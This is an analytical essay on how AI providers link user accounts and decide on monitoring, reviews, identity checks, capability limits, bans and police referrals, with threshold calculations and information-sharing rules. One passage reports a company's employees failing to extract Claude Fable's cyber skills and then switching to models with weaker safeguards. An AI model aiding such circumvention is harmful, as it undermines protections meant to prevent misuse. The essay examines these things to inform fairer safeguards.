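A provider can't know in advance which accounts are connected, so it has to collect cards, addresses and device identifiers from everyone. It can learn a lot from these combined records about people who have done nothing wrong. Two accounts that use the same home connection every night probably belong to people who live together, and a new shared address may show that one of them has moved out.

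Fair appeals require some of this data too. Husovec argues that a right to reverse decisions implies a duty to keep the disputed material until the six-month period for internal appeals ends. OpenAI's 30-day API logs would normally be gone long before then. If a provider deletes the prompts but keeps the record of a shared device, it still has the evidence for the ban, but the user can no longer use the prompts to contest it. Preserving the evidence only in disputed cases, as for blind reviews, would avoid this.

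Retained data can also reach people users never expected. In the April case about the alleged stalker, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to the woman's lawyers. The judge may have had good reason, but courts and police could request a map of linked accounts in the same way, including the accounts of people who only shared a network with a suspect.

The Digital Services Act doesn't remove this concern. It requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they come across signs of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. But according to its explanatory text, the Act doesn't provide a legal basis for profiling users to look for possible crimes, so a provider would need to justify linking accounts for that purpose under other laws.

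Storing card numbers and IP addresses as scrambled codes reduces the damage from a leak, and the software can still match two accounts if their codes are the same. The provider needs to mix a secret key into the codes and store it separately. Without the key, a computer that tries a billion addresses a second could get through all 4.3 billion older (IPv4) addresses in under five seconds. Even with a key that protects users from thieves, the provider can still see who is linked to whom.

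Deleting some data early can improve both privacy and accuracy. Internet providers reassign IP addresses, so a two-year-old address record may only link strangers. A device identifier stays informative for longer, but the AI provider needs to record when each account used the device, or it will confuse the current owner with a previous one.

A provider should use the evidence people submit in appeals only to decide those appeals, and then delete it. Bank statements and tenancy agreements contain the names of landlords, employers and relatives, which the provider could use to link more accounts. Without these limits, innocent users will have good reason not to send such documents.

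## How strong should the evidence be for each kind of action?

The evidence a provider needs depends on what it plans to do. Reading an innocent user's prompts harms her much less than banning her, so a weaker link can justify reading them. A short calculation shows how much weaker the link can be and where this reasoning goes wrong.

### A threshold for bans

Suppose a provider thinks an account has probability p of being abusive. Let H be the harm of banning an innocent user and L the harm of leaving an abusive account open. A ban does harm only if the user is innocent, so its expected harm is (1 − p)H. Leaving the account open has an expected harm of pL. A ban is therefore worth it when pL is larger than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to:

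p > H/(H + L)

If L is five times H, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. At that level, five out of six people banned are innocent, but each correct ban prevents five times as much harm as a wrongful one causes.

If L is ten thousand times H, the threshold is only about 0.01%. Suppose 100 of 100 million users are planning an attack. Half of them have a certain kind of link to a known offender, and so do 0.5% of innocent users. Banning everyone with that link would remove 50 planners and about 500,000 innocent people. Under the formula, this ban breaks even, and the provider should go ahead with it if L is slightly larger.

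One mistake in this reasoning is that L includes all the harm an attacker might do, rather than only the harm a ban would prevent. A banned user can open another account or switch to another chatbot. If the ban prevents just 1% of the expected harm, L falls to 100 times H and the threshold rises to about 1%.

The people who choose H and L may also have the wrong incentives. When a provider wrongly bans someone, it loses a subscription, while the user may lose years of work. But if it misses a killer, it may face lawsuits and worldwide publicity, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge. A provider that counts only its own losses will set the threshold for violent cases too low.

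### Comparing a ban with something milder

The formula compares a ban with doing nothing, but a provider usually has other options. Suppose a milder step does harm h to an innocent user, and r is the loss that remains if the user is abusive. If a ban would prevent the entire loss, it beats the milder step only when:

p > (H − h)/((H − h) + r)

The table uses invented figures for the case where L is ten thousand times H.

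| Alternative to a ban | Harm to an innocent user | Share of the loss it prevents | Probability of abuse needed for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 0.01% |
| Identity check | 0.02H | 90% | 0.1% |
| Review by staff | 0.01H | 99% | 1% |
| Limit on dangerous capabilities | 0.05H | 99.9% | 9% |
| Limit and review together | 0.06H | 99.99% | 48% |

The danger is the same in every row, but the threshold for a ban rises from 0.01% to 48%. A catastrophic risk is a strong reason to do something about a suspicious account, but it justifies a ban only if nothing milder would work nearly as well.

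Whether milder steps work is uncertain. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to extract the cyber skills of Claude Fable after the model's safeguards degraded the attempt. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The limit protected Fable but moved some of the problem to other models. If a limit prevented only half the loss, the table's threshold for a ban would drop from 9% to about 0.02%.

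With the same invented figures, a review is worth it for anyone with more than about a one in a million chance of being abusive, which would justify reading almost everybody's conversations. Staff time is one limit. At five minutes each, reviewing the 500,000 linked accounts would occupy about 21 full-time employees for a year, and reviewing all 100 million would occupy more than 4,000. The figures also leave out the harm to everyone else if people stop confiding in a chatbot because strangers may read what they write.

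### Should a provider trade rights this way?

Many people would reject the whole calculation because they think an innocent user has a right not to be treated as an offender, and that benefits to others can't override this right. Few people would accept a court that convicted defendants on a 0.01% probability of guilt, however terrible the crime. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In the formula, that makes H ten times L and the threshold 91%.

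Evidence is never certain, so every provider has to weigh wrongful bans against missed abusers. A provider that bans people once the probability of abuse reaches 95% is acting as if a wrongful ban were 19 times as bad as a missed abuser, even if it has never done the calculation. If it waited for certainty, it would ban no one and fail to protect scam victims, who also have rights.

This reply shows that providers have to accept some wrongful bans, but not that a large enough danger justifies any number of them. The objection is convincing for actions that treat a user as guilty. A provider could therefore require a minimum probability of guilt, such as 90%, before banning anyone for misuse, and refuse to lower it however large L is. It could still compare the harms of acting and not acting when choosing precautions that don't treat the user as guilty, such as a review or a limit on one capability.

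Requiring a minimum level of evidence before cutting off access allows little extra harm if a precaution would prevent almost all of it. The requirement allows more harm when only cutting off access would work. In that case, a short suspension while staff check the account is easier to defend than a ban, because the suspension ends if they find nothing.

### A ladder of actions

| Action | Evidence that could justify it | Harm to an innocent user |
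|---|---|---|
| Watch the account with software | One uncommon link to an account banned for its own conduct | Less privacy, usually without the user's knowledge |
| Have staff review it | A specific link, or several weaker ones with different causes | A stranger reads private conversations and may misread them |
| Verify identity | Signs that the holder is hiding who or where they are | Handing over a passport, or losing access for lack of one |
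| Restrict capabilities | A small chance of serious misuse of that capability | Worse answers or refusals in legitimate work |
| Suspend | Signs of continuing harm that milder steps can't stop | Missed deadlines and lost access to files |
| Ban | Abuse on the account itself, or strong evidence that a banned person operates it | An accusation, and permanent loss of the service |
| Refer to police | Signs of serious danger or crime, with good evidence of who is responsible | Questioning, a search or an arrest |

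A provider doesn't have to take the steps in order. If an account is sending phishing emails now, it makes sense to suspend it at once and review it afterwards. But if an account's only problem is a link to other accounts, the first two steps are usually enough, since they will often show whether anything is wrong.

More links between accounts don't always justify more severe action. If accounts share five features because their users all work for the same employer, those features are still only a reason to investigate. A conversation about how to cheat a named victim could support a ban even without any links.

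### What does an identity check prove?

Anthropic uses identity checks as a middle step when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users need a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Photocopies, student cards, digital driving licences and temporary paper IDs don't count. A check can fail because of a blurry photo, an expired document or a technical fault. Users get several attempts and can then ask for help.

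OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* describes a similar request for government ID, with no exceptions. Neither company gives a failure rate, so outsiders can't tell how many innocent people these checks exclude.

Suppose that 1,000 accounts show signs of resale, and resellers run 200 of them. If 90% of the resellers' accounts and 5% of the others fail a document check, the provider bans 180 resellers' accounts and 40 innocent users' accounts, so 82% of its bans are correct. If 20% of the innocent users' accounts fail instead, because their owners have no acceptable document or don't want to share one, the provider bans 160 of them, and 53% of its bans are correct.

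A provider could learn more from a failed identity check by recording why it failed. A forged passport is strong evidence of deception, but submitting an expired one or closing the window without uploading anything proves very little.

Passing the check doesn't prove innocence either. All ten employees of the design firm could pass, including Marta, who invented the reviews. A reseller might pay strangers to verify accounts for him. But a check can help determine whether one person runs two accounts, because a common operator is less likely if two different people verify them.

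A verified identity could also become the strongest link, since people can replace a laptop much more easily than a face. If a provider compared new users' faces and passports with those of banned users, it would be much harder to evade a ban or recover from a wrongful one. Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who users are, but also allows its partners to use it for fraud prevention. It is unclear whether that includes comparing new users with banned ones.

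Some groups face more checks because of what others have done. In February 2026, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters most often used these routes to open accounts. Proving enrolment takes a student a few minutes, so weak statistical evidence is enough to justify asking her for proof, but not to justify banning her.

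### Restricting capabilities without accusing anyone

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a very low threshold for a mild action. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model instead, because Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic knew this would frustrate many legitimate users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Someone who asked about a blood test might get a weaker answer, but she kept her account and nobody accused her of anything.

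In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the block. In its tests, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often. This is a large improvement for users, but it doesn't measure how many of the remaining blocks are mistaken. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional researchers need another way to access the stronger one.

In a trusted access programme, a provider restricts a dangerous capability for everyone, then lifts the restriction for people who show that they have a good reason to use it. This avoids much of the problem of guilt by association, because the provider doesn't need to guess who is dangerous from links between accounts. However, legitimate users who can't supply the right proof remain restricted.

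Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, expanded in October 2026, has three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks that test an organisation's own defences, and Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. No tier on its own covers work for clients, so a security firm needs separate approval for that. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a public credential needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. A skilled tester who has just started out alone would meet neither requirement.

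OpenAI's cyber programme, now called Daybreak, also has tiers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company wanted "clear, objective criteria" so that it wouldn't decide arbitrarily who gets access. It hasn't said how many people it turned away.

OpenAI requires applicants for trusted access in biology to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*). Its specialised biology model, GPT‑Rosalind, has been available worldwide since September, but only to eligible organisations, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

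| Route | Who can apply | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations that pay for Claude | People on the free plan |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Testers who apply as individuals |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review involving the US government | Most operators of critical infrastructure |
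| OpenAI, Daybreak for individuals | Adults in certain regions with a paid plan and a physical security key | Under-18s, and people in other regions |
| OpenAI, biology research | Vetted organisations | Independent scientists |

Some of these requirements are easy to understand and meet. For example, a user without a security key can buy one. A failed verification is much harder to respond to, because OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or give details of the checks behind it.

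OpenAI also corrected a technical fault in Daybreak's verification process, removed access from the individual accounts affected, and apologised. Those users had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of getting back in. OpenAI doesn't explain the fault. If the fault had let unsuitable people in, it was reasonable to check all the affected users again, but those who had qualified honestly still lost access because of OpenAI's error.

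Trusted access can favour users because of their associations. An employee may get a dangerous capability because her employer passed the check, even though the provider knows little about her. OpenAI partly addresses this by requiring organisations in its biology programme to have controls against insider misuse. The organisations must also name someone to monitor access and report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

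The main advantage of refusing special access over banning an account is that a mistake does less harm. A security researcher whom Anthropic turns down keeps the ordinary models and any lower tier she qualified for, and can reapply after seven days. Losing Daybreak access doesn't delete a user's ChatGPT account or chats. The provider must not then count the refusal against the applicant in other decisions, or someone who only lacked a certificate could be suspected of a crime.

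Some restrictions need no information about individuals. Anthropic, for example, now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training a rival model. This reduces the harm an undetected reseller can do, so the provider can demand stronger evidence before banning anyone for resale.

### When to suspend, ban or call the police

A suspension should have an end date, because even a temporary one can stop someone from working. If staff haven't found evidence by then, the provider should reopen the account, perhaps while continuing to monitor it automatically. The provider should also require stronger evidence when a suspension affects more people. For example, suspending all 60 of a company's accounts because of one immediately harms 60 users.

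Anthropic bans accounts for distillation when it is "confident" that their requests belong to an illicit campaign, but it doesn't define "confident". The word could mean 90% or 99.9%. Among 10,000 banned accounts, about 1,000 would be mistakes at 90% confidence and about 10 at 99.9%.

Another case shows why each account needs its own evidence. Anthropic found a network of dating apps in which about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude personas and the rest were paid workers. The operators had built the apps to hide this from app-store reviewers. Anthropic banned both a large set of throwaway organisations created for the operation and "the accounts held directly by the operator's employees".

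The decision about the throwaway organisations is easy because they existed to run the deception. An employee who used his own account to hide features from reviewers also took part in it. But if a receptionist with the same employer used her account only to plan a holiday, her job is not evidence of misuse. Anthropic doesn't disclose what the employees did with their accounts.

A report to the police needs good evidence that there is a danger or a crime, and also good evidence of who is responsible. A detailed plan to attack a school may be urgent even if the provider thinks there is only a 10% chance that the writer is serious. But if the plan came from one account and the name from another, and the only link between them is a second-hand phone, the provider has to make that clear in the report, or officers may go to the wrong house.

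Even a correct identification may not show whether the user was coerced. In the Cambodian scam case, OpenAI found conversations that mentioned apparent detention, escape attempts and the possible criminal liability of people forced to work as scammers, but it couldn't determine any particular person's circumstances. Closing the accounts was right either way, because they were being used to cheat people. A report to the authorities should include the signs of coercion, since the user may need rescue rather than prosecution.

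### Sharing an indicator or a verdict

The Cambodian case also shows why companies share information. The scammers wrote messages with ChatGPT and contacted their targets on services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, so no single company could see the whole operation. OpenAI started from WhatsApp's lead, then found its own evidence, including forged passports and fake dating profiles. After banning the accounts, it passed further indicators to other companies and the authorities.

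Companies can share indicators, which are observations such as "this web domain hosted a fake trading site in June", or verdicts, which are conclusions about someone, such as "this user is a scammer". A company that receives an indicator can look for it in its own records and examine what it finds, but a company that receives a verdict without the evidence can only trust or ignore the verdict.

Suppose the provider that banned Marta tells a competitor that her company's card paid for an account that wrote fake reviews. The competitor finds the other employees' accounts and sees that nearly all contain ordinary design work. If the provider instead sends ten names marked "fake reviews", nine people who wrote no fake reviews could lose access to both services.

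Shared verdicts also change the threshold for a ban. A freelancer who could easily cope with losing one of five chatbots could lose their career if all five banned them. With L at five times H, the threshold was 17%. If sharing makes a wrongful ban ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to 67%. Sharing also makes bans more effective, because the offender can't simply move to another service. Even if that doubled the loss prevented, the threshold would still be 50%.

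Anthropic's handling of the dating apps was closer to sharing indicators. It published web domains, an IP address and the names of app packages, and limited the list to infrastructure it believed the operators controlled. It said it had observed the IP address in April 2026. It also gave Apple and Google the details they needed about the apps' publishers.

Recipients can still misuse such a list. One of the domains belonged to the website where the paid workers did their jobs, so a company that banned everyone who had visited it would ban any visiting journalists along with the workers. If Google applied its rule on "related" developer accounts to one of the publishers, a freelancer's other clients could lose their apps too. Calling something an indicator doesn't help if the recipient's software bans every match. A match should lead the recipient to watch or review an account, and the recipient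 should need its own evidence to go further.

### Sources, confidence and expiry dates

Companies can also mistake their own suspicions for confirmation. Suppose provider A is 80% sure that an account holder is a scammer and tells provider B, which bans the same person without checking. A then hears about the ban and treats it as independent evidence with a weight of 10, which raises the odds from 4:1 to 40:1. A is now almost 98% sure, although B's ban added no new evidence.

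Each shared record should state who made the original observation and what they saw. Anthropic says that industry partners sometimes corroborated its attributions in the distillation cases. A partner that found the same actors before hearing from Anthropic adds a lot of evidence. A partner that looked only after a tip can add some if it found new conduct, but not if it only matched Anthropic's list.

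The record also needs a confidence level for each claim. OpenAI concluded that the scam accounts "very likely" originated in Cambodia and that the network was "likely" operating in or around the city of Poipet. A recipient that stored only "Poipet scammers" would lose both qualifications and might suspect ordinary residents. Percentages are less likely than words to be lost when the record is copied, and a recipient can combine them when a conclusion depends on several uncertain claims.

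Expiry dates matter because links between accounts become less reliable over time. If internet providers reassign 5% of home IP addresses each month, about 54% of a list of scammers' addresses will still belong to the same households after a year, and 29% after two years. An address record might reasonably expire after a few weeks.

For Marta's company card, a useful record might read:

"This card paid for an account that we banned on May 4 for writing fake reviews. We saw the reviews ourselves. We are 95% sure that the card belongs to an employer, so other employees probably use it. Review any matching account before acting. Delete this record by November 4."

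If the first provider later reverses a ban, it should tell everyone who received a record based on it. An expiry date on each record limits the damage if someone doesn't receive the correction. For example, the provider might learn in June that it banned the wrong person, but one partner might miss the message. If that partner's record expires in November, it won't block the person indefinitely.
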